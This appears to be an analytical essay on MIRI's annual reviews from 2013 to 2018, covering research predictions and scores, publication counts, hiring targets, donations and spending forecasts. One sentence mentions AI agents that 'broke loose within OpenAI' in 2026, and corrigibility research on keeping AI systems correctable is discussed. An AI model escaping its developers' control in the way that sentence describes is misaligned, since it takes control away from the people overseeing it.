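# MIRI's annual reviews: goals, results and admitted shortfalls, 2013 to 2018

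## What the annual reviews are and who wrote them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems smarter than people. For each year from 2013 to 2018, one of its managers published an annual review on its blog, covering what MIRI had meant to do that year, what it did, who joined, how much money came in, and where the work fell short. The reviewers were therefore judging an organisation they helped to run.

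Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Its stated purpose on early tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By the late 2000s it was putting much of its effort into reaching a wider public, mainly through the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012. Singularity University took over the Summit in December 2012, and the institute adopted its present name on 30 January 2013. On 13 April its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would put less effort into outreach and turn to mathematical research. He opened the first annual review by noting that eight months had passed since that change and asking what had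 worked.

In 2013 MIRI called the new work Friendly AI research, meaning technical work on designing an AI that can improve itself and still keep humane values. In late 2014 and early 2015 MIRI published its agent foundations agenda, which is mathematical and covers how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust its successors. One of its problems is how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), followed in July 2016. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor led this agenda, which concentrated on making advanced machine learning systems tolerant of their designers' errors and on specifying what the systems should value.

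The reviews cover six years from the middle of a research programme that MIRI has since largely given up. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2025) said that technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, and that it has since worked to raise an alarm about the race to superintelligent AI. It now has a communications team and a governance team, and supports only a small amount of technical research in-house.

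### Dates and authors

| Year reviewed | Author | Published | Delay after year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Luke Muehlhauser | Five posts, 20 December 2013 to 2 April 2014 | 92 days (last post) |
| 2014 | Luke Muehlhauser | 22 March 2015 | 81 days |
| 2015 | Malo Bourgon | 29 July 2016 | 211 days |
| 2016 | Malo Bourgon | 28 March 2017 | 87 days |
| 2017 | Malo Bourgon | 28 November 2018 | 332 days |
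| 2018 | Malo Bourgon | 31 May 2019 | 151 days |

The delay for 2013 was shorter than it looks, because Muehlhauser's "2013" ran from March 2013 through February 2014 and the last of the five posts came out about a month after that period ended. The delay for 2017 was more serious. Twenty months passed between the review of 2016 and the review of 2017, during which MIRI began a set of programming-heavy projects (its "new research directions") and increasingly kept its results private. Anyone following MIRI in the meantime had to rely on its strategy updates and fundraising appeals.

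Muehlhauser came to the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. In May 2015 he announced that he was leaving for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) that would soon both assess and fund MIRI. Nate Soares, a researcher, succeeded him as director, but Malo Bourgon, whose background at MIRI was in operations, took over the reviews. According to the first review, Bourgon was testing and installing office systems, and MIRI had just obtained a work visa for him. He became chief operating officer in March 2016, wrote his first review four months later, and is now chief executive.

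Who wrote the reviews affects how to read their verdicts on research. Muehlhauser warned in 2013 that he would usually be speaking for himself, since MIRI's staff held a variety of views. Bourgon's reviews were more collaborative. He thanked three colleagues for substantial contributions at the end of the review for 2016, and the research assessments in the review for 2018 came from Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work and had also made the predictions. Garrabrant was therefore judging his own group's work against his own forecast. This was far from an external audit, but not necessarily a bad arrangement, since few people outside the group could have judged the mathematics.

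Bourgon's author page on the blog lists the 2017 and 2018 fundraiser posts as well as the reviews of those years. He told donors what MIRI expected to spend and later reported what it had spent.

### From a personal essay to a checklist

Muehlhauser planned the 2013 review as six posts: operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, Friendly AI research, fundraising, and a strategic plan for mid-2014. He called it a "qualitative and personal self-review". At the start of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he explained that it was qualitative because MIRI had not yet found numbers that adequately tracked what it cared about.

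The operations post shows what he meant by personal. Muehlhauser explained that MIRI had become much better at getting things done, but the improvements had taken too much of the executives' time, so MIRI had made little progress on measurement and experiments. He then went through what he could have done differently (delegating more, and sooner) and what he was doing about it. He also included a good deal of detail about payroll providers, visa rules and time-tracking software, partly because he suspected that other nonprofit executives could use it. A reader learns a lot about how MIRI ran, but it would be hard to compare the post with the next year's and tell whether MIRI had done better or worse.

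Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's review of 2014 as a single post. He explained in a footnote that 2013 had been an unusually complicated year, with its change of focus, and that the five-part review "simply took more effort to produce than it was worth." The new review also moved to the calendar year. MIRI had made this easier by switching to accrual accounting, which records income and costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when the cash moves. January and February 2014 fall into both reviews, so adding their totals would count some things twice.

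The 2014 post was also the first to check results systematically against goals, before Bourgon took over. Muehlhauser had published a strategic plan for mid-2014 whose three top goals were more technical research, more recruiting of researchers, and fundraising. In the review, he went through the year's work by department and usually said how it compared with what MIRI had intended. Strategic research and outreach closely matched the earlier goals, apart from an ebook delayed until 2015, but the research programme grew less than planned. His assessments are brief, often a single sentence, but readers can check them against the published plan.

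He promised another strategic plan within a couple of months. By then he was leaving, and MIRI released no mid-year plan in 2015, as Bourgon noted in the following review. Instead it published a set of strategies, each conditional on how much that summer's fundraiser raised, so Bourgon had less definite goals to review against.

He organised the account of research by problem. For each area of the agent foundations agenda, he stated how much progress MIRI had expected in 2015 and how much it had made, at first in words such as "limited" and "modest". Under each heading, he described the main results and included a full publication list that readers could expand. He then listed outreach, hiring and fundraising activities in bullet points. He left out strategy almost entirely because Soares was to cover it in a separate post a few weeks later.

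That division of labour lasted. Bourgon's reviews cover past work, and MIRI's plans appear in separate posts, either strategy updates, usually by Soares, or fundraising appeals. To check whether MIRI kept a promise, a reader will often have to find the post where MIRI made it, which the review may not link to.

The review of 2016 is the most helpful for checking MIRI's results against its goals. Bourgon wrote that he would compare the year's activities with MIRI's "previously stated goals and predictions". Near the end, he listed three goals outstanding from mid-2015, quoting each one, linking to its source and giving its current status, so a donor could quickly see what had happened to each. One was to hire one or two specialists in type theory, a branch of logic used in proof-checking software. MIRI said it expected to leave the role unfilled for at least another six months while it hired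 other researchers.

The 2017 review used scores from 1 to 5 instead of words, and Bourgon added a section comparing actual spending with the budget. He also apologised for the delay, explaining that he had felt a catalogue of the year's activities would be much less informative without the 2018 update, Soares's long post on the new research directions. That post appeared on 22 November 2018 and the review six days later, in the same week that the 2018 fundraiser opened. The excuse is partly reasonable, since readers would have learned little from a list of work on projects that MIRI had not yet described. But making the review depend on another document meant that the late post also delayed MIRI's account of its year. MIRI promised the next review in the first quarter of 2019 and published it on 31 May, two months after the deadline.

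### What took the place of the reviews

MIRI published no review of 2019, and the review of 2018 seems to have been its last. Bourgon had already dropped new research predictions from that review because he could not easily predict how much of its 2019 research MIRI would make public. MIRI could still have used a 2019 review to check its hiring target of ten new research staff by the end of that year, though Bourgon thought six to eight most likely.

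MIRI followed up on the hiring goal in its December 2019 fundraiser post, where it reminded donors that two years earlier it had set out to hire around ten researchers, and reported how that had gone. This post is the nearest thing to a review of 2019. On 21 December 2020, Bourgon published "2020 Updates and Strategy", which looked back at the research begun in 2017, found progress slow and concluded that MIRI needed to change course. "2020 Updates and Strategy" assessed an earlier plan, but it was not an annual review in the old form.

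There are fewer such documents after that. MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed in April 2024. In January 2024 MIRI published a "Mission and Strategy Update", which mainly announced new priorities. According to the summary in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and its new top priority was public communication and policy change. At the end of that year MIRI (2024) published a "status update", which explained, among other things, that it had dropped a planned fundraiser because it held just over two years of reserves.

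The fundraiser finally took place in December 2025, the first in six years. The post that launched it is closer in content to the old reviews. In it, MIRI went through the year's work team by team, covering the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and the interviews around it, meetings with policymakers, and a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It also set out plans for 2026 and a budget, but it did not compare any of the year's work with the previous year's goals. MIRI said only that it was early to judge the book's effect, though there were promising signs. It hoped to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication work. Twelve years earlier, Muehlhauser had said his review had to be qualitative because he lacked good measures, and MIRI seems to have been in much the same position in 2025, with something harder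 to measure.

MIRI did publicly check one target from that post. In June 2026, its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) compared the $6 million MIRI had asked for with the $3.4 million it had raised, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave the split between old and new donors, described how the money had come in late, and suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have kept some supporters away. Two later gifts more than closed the gap: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The accounting is up to the standard of Bourgon's fundraising sections, but the recap covers only the fundraiser and doesn't report whether the communications or governance work had gone to plan.

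It is also the most recent look back at MIRI's own goals. A September 2026 post by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was written for the book's first anniversary. Part of it is headed "Year in Review", but that part covers events in the AI industry, such as the AI agents that broke loose within OpenAI that spring. On 3 December 2026, the six latest posts on MIRI's blog included policy memos and the launch of a news channel called AI StopWatch, but no annual review or appeal for a 2026 fundraiser.

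## How research goals were compared with results

### Verdicts in words

Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's first year of Friendly AI research by stating its goals, describing what had happened, and answering yes or no to whether the goals had been met. He had no forecasts or scores to work from. MIRI (2014) published the review on 18 February as the fourth of its five posts about 2013.

The work consisted of research workshops and descriptions of open problems in articles, talks and tutorials. MIRI wanted this work to identify people it should hire, introduce other researchers to the agenda, and produce concrete progress on the problems. Muehlhauser concluded that it had done all three, though the evidence was better for some than for others.

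His hiring prediction was the most accurate. He expected MIRI to hire two workshop participants in the first half of 2014, and according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares both joined that April.

On exposure, Muehlhauser could point to five workshops with 35 researchers in total, and to 227 serious applications for future workshops. MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of the 60, 23 came to a workshop during the year, and about half of those 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. A researcher counted as exposed after a day or two of tutorials, but Muehlhauser had also hoped these people would go on to do Friendly AI work independently, and they did less of it than he had hoped. He noted that the participants were bright but almost all under 30, with few publications, and that the senior researchers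 he wanted to work with often found MIRI's writing too informal or unclear. By June, in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he had concluded that newcomers needed better tutorials and more time before they could contribute much. MIRI planned to hold its research workshops mostly or solely for people who already knew the problems.

His subjective impression of progress was that MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012. He said this was less impressive than it sounds because 2013 was the first year MIRI had tried to produce such research. He added that, including unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had done far more in the earlier period than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013.

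None of these verdicts was based on a threshold. In its plan for the year, MIRI (2013) listed things to do (hold workshops, describe problems, host visiting fellows) but didn't specify how many hires or results would count as success. It did estimate that later workshops would have four to eight participants. They had 8, 11, 11 and 13, and Muehlhauser reported those numbers without comparing them to the estimate.

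He was more cautious in the post on strategic research (research on how AI will develop and what anyone can usefully do about it now). MIRI had five aims for this research but no quantitative measure for any of them, so he relied on his own impressions and on conversations with a few people who followed the work closely.

- **Testing MIRI's assumptions:** the year's work had weakly confirmed some and taken small steps towards testing others.
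- **Learning things that bear on strategy:** it had led to small changes of view, for instance about the future of computer hardware.
- **Helping other researchers contribute:** he had no good sense of this, and expected any effect to take years.
- **Building relationships:** yes, through many of the interviews with experts.
- **Explaining parts of MIRI's view:** he had no good measure, but readers often told him that a post had been clarifying.

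That is one clear yes out of five, yet according to the summary at the top of the post, the work largely accomplished its goals. On the second aim, Muehlhauser acknowledged that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find evidence that doubled the odds on a single important strategic question. If so, a year of blog posts and interviews was unlikely to show much, and a yearly check was a poor way to judge the work.

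He did set one numerical target, which was to publish at least four interviews a month in 2014. He chose this because each interview took a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis. MIRI exceeded the target by publishing 54 that year, although it decided halfway through the year that interviews were bringing diminishing returns.

MIRI's goals for technical research in 2014 again gave directions but no amounts. Muehlhauser judged that year's growth too small against a figure that only he knew, and mainly blamed a lack of staff to start new recruiting efforts.

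### From words to scores

Soares also said how much progress he expected in each research area. In 2017, he replaced his verbal ratings with numerical scores, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* explains that an area's score depends on its largest result, so ten modest results in a year still earn a 3. The scores also can't be added together, since three "limited" scores do not equal one "modest" score. A prediction reflected both how likely an important result was and how large it would be. For example, the 2 predicted for logical uncertainty in 2017 meant that Soares thought small progress was most likely and a large insight was improbable.

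In the table, each cell gives the predicted score and then the actual one.

| Area | What it is about | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (later "embedded world-models") | Giving probabilities to unproved mathematical claims; learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | Working out what would follow from each possible choice | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
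| Vingean reflection | Trusting a successor smarter than oneself | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | merged |
| Error tolerance | Staying correctable when the designers have made mistakes | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | merged |
| Value specification | Telling a system what to value | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | merged |
| Robust delegation | Most of the three areas above, merged | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | Keeping a system's parts from working at cross purposes | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |
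| Other | Remaining alignment research, including machine learning work | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |

MIRI's reviews of 2015, 2016 and 2018 each give five pairs of predicted and actual scores. The review of 2017, in which Bourgon scored only decision theory, embedded world-models and robust delegation, gives three. Of these 18 results, three beat the prediction, nine matched it and six fell below it. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) also has 2017 scores for the five old areas. Using those instead gives 20 results, of which four beat the prediction, ten matched it and six fell below it.

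Many of the predictions behind this apparently decent record were not public in time to count as forecasts. Soares wrote down in 2016 how 2015 had gone relative to his expectations. He made his predictions for 2016 early that year, but MIRI published them only in August and promised to publish sooner from 2017 on. MIRI published only eight predictions reasonably early in the year they covered. One result beat its prediction, four matched and three fell short.

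A match between prediction and result may not require much skill. Soares and then Garrabrant predicted a 3 for decision theory four years in a row, and it got a 3 in three of them. Across all 18 pairs, the predictions were off by a total of 17 steps. Someone who knew nothing about the research would have done slightly worse by guessing 2 every time (19 steps off) or 3 every time (21 steps off). This is only a rough check, because it treats the steps as equal, which they aren't.

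A donor can still use the scores to see where MIRI's researchers thought they were making progress and where the year had surprised them. A third of the results are below the prediction, so the graders weren't simply giving themselves good marks. But an outsider can't tell from the scores how much progress a 3 represents, because MIRI gave no examples in advance of what would earn one, and a 3 from Soares may not equal a 3 from Garrabrant. A high score also didn't mean that anyone could use the result. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, acknowledged that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, MIRI's most celebrated result, and weren't supposed to. He valued it because it had made MIRI less confused about something.

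### A success and a shortfall

Logical induction came out of the area that did best. Bourgon explained that good probabilities for unproved claims should respect known logical relationships. For example, if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outcomes should add up to at most 1. Good probabilities should also reflect observed patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π expects 8s and 3s equally often, without having a proof. In 2015 MIRI found one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Splitting the problem in two was probably the main reason for the area's 5 in 2015, where Soares had expected a 3.

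In his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls realizing in February 2016 that he could combine them by treating the probabilities as prices in a betting market. Each day, a gambler with limited starting money sees the prices and may bet. If the prices of two incompatible claims keep adding up to more than 1, a gambler can profit repeatedly by selling both. If the market keeps overpricing the digit 8, another gambler can profit by betting against it. Both demands therefore follow from a single one, that no such gambler can win without limit. *Logical Induction* (2016) makes this demand precise for betting strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, and gives an algorithm that satisfies it.

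The algorithm also forms accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. That made it unexpectedly useful for Vingean reflection, an area MIRI had meant to give less attention in 2016. The area was predicted to score 1 that year and scored 4. Soares predicted a 1 again for 2017, and it got another 4. These were the two largest gaps between prediction and result in the record.

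The correct prediction of a 5 for logical uncertainty in 2016 deserves less credit, because Garrabrant had found the core of the result six months before MIRI published the prediction. The same post also mentioned that a sizable result was coming. Soares had made the prediction privately at some earlier point, which may have been before or after the discovery.

In 2015, MIRI made less progress than it expected on error tolerance. Much of this area concerns corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. MIRI gave the area middling priority, put some effort into it and expected modest progress, but fixed only minor defects in its understanding. Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or that it might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty, since a corrigible system has to model people who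 are unsure what their own preferences imply.

For 2016 MIRI made the area a much higher priority. It was one of the two main subjects of the new machine learning agenda, which was to take up about half of the research effort. Soares again predicted a 3 and it again got a 1. This time MIRI attributed the result to the work being at a very early stage, and to researchers spending much of the year writing up earlier results, which Soares counted among MIRI's main errors of 2016. MIRI mentioned another setback only in a footnote on fundraising. It had won a $75,000 grant for a corrigibility project with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but the project was cancelled because MIRI could not fill the postdoctoral post in time.

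The two reviews gave several reasons for the shortfall but didn't show which one mattered. More research time would have helped little if the problem itself was the obstacle, but MIRI could fix the shortfall by writing less if the obstacle was the writing. Soares lowered his prediction to 1 for 2017, and the area then got a 2.

### How the low scores disappeared

A reader of only the 2017 review would not have learned of this shortfall. Garrabrant had redrawn the research areas by then, with good reason, because some of the newest work, on AI systems that give rise to parts with goals of their own, did not fit the old areas well. That work became the basis of subsystem alignment. But he also placed most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification under robust delegation, and MIRI converted the old scores to match.

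In every year, the translated score equals the highest of the three it replaced. This fits the rule that only the largest result counts, but it hides the failures. In 2016, the predicted and actual scores were 1 and 4 for Vingean reflection, 3 and 1 for error tolerance, and 3 and 2 for value specification. The translated scores were 3 and 4, which made two shortfalls and one badly wrong forecast look like a slightly better year than expected.

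In a March 2018 post, MIRI warned that the new areas made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, and it also gave the old scores. In its review that November, MIRI linked to the post but left out the warning and the old scores.

The review also gives the wrong 2016 prediction for embedded world-models, which covers the old area of logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. It lists a 3, but Soares had predicted "sizable", a 5, and MIRI printed that prediction in August 2016, in the review of 2016, in the 2017 strategy post and in March 2018. The most likely cause is a copying mistake, since the line just above, for 2015, correctly has a 3. The 3 for robust delegation also differs from the 2016 review, which had "limited" for Vingean reflection, but that difference comes from the merger.

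The combined effect is large. The 2017 review lists nine pairs of predicted and actual scores for 2015 to 2017. The result beat the prediction in four pairs and matched it in five, or three and six once the slip is corrected. Either way there are no shortfalls, whereas the earlier reviews had recorded three, all in error tolerance and value specification.

### Scoring only what MIRI published

By 2017 the scores also no longer covered all of the research. That spring MIRI decided to keep its exploratory new work private at least until late in the year. This policy grew into nondisclosure by default, under which MIRI keeps most results internal unless it explicitly decides to release them, usually because it expects a specific benefit to safety.

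Soares gave two main reasons. The first was that nobody can easily tell in advance what a theoretical insight will lead to. MIRI's results might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to protect against rounding errors and does nothing to make computers faster. In that case, he said, MIRI should spread them widely. They might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Results of that kind might help others build dangerous AI sooner. His second reason was that researchers who worried about this were holding back from ideas they had not yet explored, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

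Soares acknowledged that the first argument is weaker if advanced AI is close, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence how anyone builds it. MIRI's staff had moved towards shorter timelines in 2017, but he said that they still disagreed about timelines and that he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI came soon. The second argument is hard for others to weigh because it rests on what researchers said about their own thinking.

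He expected substantial drawbacks: MIRI would get less feedback, find it harder to recruit and collaborate, and make it harder for donors to know whether the work was worth supporting. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, an outside survey, found that even the published agent foundations work was hard to assess independently, because it was abstract and rarely had any immediate application. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), however, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought it useful for one organisation to try such a policy, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

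The 2018 scores were almost impossible to interpret because Garrabrant scored only published work, and MIRI had kept more of its research private than he had assumed when he made his predictions. Decision theory scored 2 against a prediction of 3, embedded world-models 1 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. Subsystem alignment and other work each scored 2, as predicted. A low score could mean that MIRI made little progress that year or that it made good progress and kept it private. MIRI cautioned that the scores weren't meant to be a good proxy for its overall progress, and it made no new predictions.

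Dates also affected the scores. Garrabrant thought a result on embedded world-models by MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat was worth a 2. MIRI produced the result in 2017 but wrote it up in 2018, so Garrabrant counted it towards 2017, which already had a 2, and left 2018 with a 1.

For its private work, MIRI returned to describing progress in words instead of scores. It said progress had been "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though significantly slower than it would have liked. MIRI had never published those expectations. It could have given each private project a predicted and an actual score without revealing anything about the project's content. Outsiders could not have checked the scores, but they could have seen whether MIRI was meeting its own forecasts.

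## What the reviews counted: publications, staff and money

Outsiders could count MIRI's papers, researchers and dollars, but they could not check its progress scores. The money figures are the most reliable. For four of the five years from 2014 to 2018, the contributions MIRI reported match its tax returns to within half a percent. The paper counts are much less useful, because some papers are counted in two years and MIRI soon stopped giving totals. The staff numbers are hard to follow, because MIRI set a new hiring goal without reporting the outcome of the first.

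### Papers and interviews

Muehlhauser made the only comparison of technical output between two years. MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, compared with 10 in 2013. The increase is hard to interpret because, according to his footnote, seven of the 10 were unusually short reports from a December 2013 workshop, and one of the 14 was a series of blog posts that he called "semi-technical". Without these, the count rises from 3 to 13, but Muehlhauser didn't say how long those 13 were, so some of them may also have been short.

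The count of 10 also omits two papers from his earlier list of 12, which appeared in MIRI's account of its 2013 research. One is a short philosophical paper, and the other is about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. He may have moved the second to 2014, where a paper on the same puzzle appears.

There was some double counting in strategic research too. For 2013, MIRI listed 12 papers and book chapters, 23 analysis posts and 16 interviews with experts. For 2014, it listed 5, 15 and 54. Two of the five papers for 2014 were already on the 2013 list. One of them, "Why We Need Friendly AI", came out online in 2013 and in a journal the next year, so it could reasonably count in either year but not both. The four book chapters on the 2013 list dated from 2011 and 2012. The numbers cover what reached the public in a given year, so they are a poor guide to how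 much work MIRI did that year.

MIRI published fewer than three interviews a month in the second half of 2013 and four and a half a month in 2014, which beat its target. But it had started nearly all of the 2014 interviews by early that year, and it was winding down its interviews by midyear.

Bourgon gave no comparable total for 2015. He sorted the papers in each research area by when MIRI did the research and when it published the result, which is more informative than a total that would depend on which date was used. Nine papers in the five areas came out in 2015, but seven of them were based on earlier research, and Muehlhauser had already counted three of those seven among his 14 for 2014. Ten papers were based on research done in 2015, and eight of them appeared in 2016 or were still forthcoming. MIRI also had four sets of results from 2015 that it had not formally published.

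Bourgon did assess where the papers appeared. In mid-2015 MIRI had aimed for a few high-quality publications in elite venues. A year later he cited two papers at UAI, which he considered more prestigious than most conferences MIRI had published in, and a handful elsewhere. He called this "moderate (but not great)" progress. By 2018 most of the items under each research heading were forum posts, and MIRI was keeping much of its work private, so a count of publications would mainly have measured how much it chose to release.

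### The research team

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Muehlhauser defended this ratio in February 2014, arguing that MIRI should hire enough operations staff to spare its researchers paperwork, because people who can run an institute are easier to find than people who can do Friendly AI research. But in MIRI's operations review two months earlier, he had written that he didn't intend to hire more full-time operations staff unless the work expanded significantly, because growing by hiring was difficult and risky.

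This caution may well have contributed to a shortage of staff to do recruiting, though he didn't draw the connection. He later blamed that shortage for the research programme's slow growth in 2014. By March 2015 he had brought in two contractors, one to look after MIRI's local study groups and one to help organise the summer workshops.

Fallenstein and Soares brought MIRI's research team to three in April 2014. Muehlhauser counted four in his review of that year because Patrick LaVictoire had joined in the month he published it. The team doubled from three to six during 2015. MIRI hired four research fellows (its term for full-time permanent researchers), including LaVictoire, while Soares left research to run the institute. That summer MIRI also set the goal of a "roughly ten-person core research team".

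MIRI slowed its hiring in the first half of 2016 to settle in its recent hires. The only new researcher Bourgon named for that year was Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow (a junior post lasting one or two years). In March 2017 MIRI counted seven fellows, including Carey. Bourgon described growth as "somewhat slower than expected" and thought MIRI would reach ten fellows within three to four months.

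He didn't return to that goal in MIRI's review of 2017, where he named five new research staff but gave no total for the team. Some researchers had left. MIRI (2017) mentioned in a footnote to its December fundraiser post that it had made fewer net additions than it had budgeted for because of higher turnover.

In December 2019, MIRI (2019) told donors that it had gained eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would bring the total to 20. If the eight is net of departures, the team had about 11 people at the end of 2017, so MIRI may have reached ten a few months late. But the 2019 total included software engineers, whom MIRI had only begun to hire in 2017, so the number of core researchers at the end of 2017 could have been lower.

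MIRI tracked its next target much better. In December 2017 it set out to hire around ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. The following November, MIRI (2018) reported two hires and called ten "doable (though ambitious)". By May 2019, in MIRI's review of 2018, Bourgon counted three hires and had lowered his forecast to six to eight. The final count was eight, two short of the target, with a ninth person due to start in February 2020. One team member was on a six-month trial, so there may have been only seven permanent hires.

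Part of the optimism in 2018 came from a new series of workshops for programmers. Bourgon said that around ten of that year's participants had a good chance of joining MIRI within a year. Five people joined in 2019 through all routes combined.

No review after 2013 gives the total staff size. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an online copy of the 2018 tax return, reports 26 employees, a figure that probably includes some of that year's interns.

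### Contributions

The table lists each review's total alongside the calendar-year figures from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects MIRI's tax returns.

| Year | Contributions in the review | Contributions on the tax return | Spending on the tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $1.57 million (March 2013 to February 2014) | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |
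| 2014 | $1,237,557 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 |
| 2018 | just over $5.1 million | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 |

The returns draw on MIRI's own books, so a close match doesn't prove that the books were right, but outside accountants did look at them every year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an accountant's review, which is a lighter check than an audit, for each year from 2012 to 2015. Full audits begin with 2016, when MIRI raised more than $2 million and California law required one.

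The 2013 figure covers a different period because money from the winter fundraiser often arrived as late as February. It is the sum of the items MIRI listed, excluding $89,000 of in-kind donations, which the later reviews also leave out. After MIRI switched to calendar years and accrual accounting, it counted a gift promised in December towards that year even if the money arrived in January.

These changes affect even the comparison between 2013 and 2014. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had raised slightly less in 2014 than in 2013, but slightly more excluding the large gifts from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer. With the March-to-February total, contributions fell by 21% and giving by other donors grew by 8%. With the tax return for 2013, contributions fell by only 7% and giving by other donors grew by about 40%, assuming the return lists McCaleb's gift at roughly the value MIRI gave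 it. Other donors gave more in either case, but readers couldn't have told how much more.

MIRI also missed its fundraising goal for 2014. In his last post about 2013, Muehlhauser announced a goal of raising $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015, which he called a stretch goal that MIRI might well miss. In the review he acknowledged that MIRI fell "far short" of a "very ambitious" goal, but he didn't repeat the number. In calendar year 2014, MIRI raised 73% of that amount, about $460,000 less than the goal.

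He defended the result by saying that MIRI had decided, soon after setting the goal, to concentrate on recruiting, and that this was the right choice. But heavy fundraising was still one of the three top goals in MIRI's plan that June, and recruiting also fell short of his hopes. The choice may have been right, since MIRI was short of staff for either task, but the year's results are weak evidence for it.

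Bourgon was more open about the next such goal. In January 2016 MIRI had said it would need to take in close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. He quoted this goal in the review of 2016 and called the $2.3 million taken in that year a preliminary fulfilment of it. That total included a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a biologist who later joined MIRI's board. Without these two gifts, the total would have been lower than in 2015, although 2015 also had some one-off gifts.

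Large gifts of cryptocurrency distort the record more. McCaleb's gift of XRP, worth about $525,000 when it arrived, was a third of the 2013 total. In 2017 cryptocurrency made up about 42% of contributions, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Bourgon gave the total without cryptocurrency as about $3.4 million, one and a half times what MIRI had raised in 2016. In 2018 cryptocurrency's share fell to 23%. Other contributions came to about $4 million, roughly a sixth more than in 2017, although the overall total fell by 12%.

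MIRI's year-end fundraisers closely followed the cryptocurrency market. The 2017 campaign raised $2.5 million, twice its highest target. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), the 2018 campaign raised about $952,000, between its first target of $500,000 and its second of $1.2 million. Only about 6% came from cryptocurrency holders.

Only the 2018 total doesn't match the tax return. The return's figure is about $400,000 higher, whereas Bourgon had warned only that his figures might "vary slightly" from the audited accounts because of differences in how MIRI tracked donations. The review may have excluded gifts earmarked for AI Impacts, a separate research group housed at MIRI. The November 2018 fundraiser post left them out of its running total, although the 2015 total had included $80,480 of them. The return in Siviq also has an increase of $385,134 in funds that donors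 had restricted to a particular purpose or time, which is close to the gap but could be a coincidence. Contributions fell by 6% in 2018 according to the tax returns, less than the 12% fall in the reviews' totals.

### Spending against forecasts

Bourgon's spending forecasts were close in 2016 and 2017, but MIRI overspent heavily in the next two years.

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
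| 2016 | $1.83 million | $1.73 million | −5% |
| 2017 | $2.25 million | just under $2.1 million | −7% |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million | +34% |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million | +25% |

He reasonably called the 2017 projections fairly accurate. But the largest difference arose because the researchers on the machine learning agenda left, so MIRI saved money partly by having a smaller team than it wanted.

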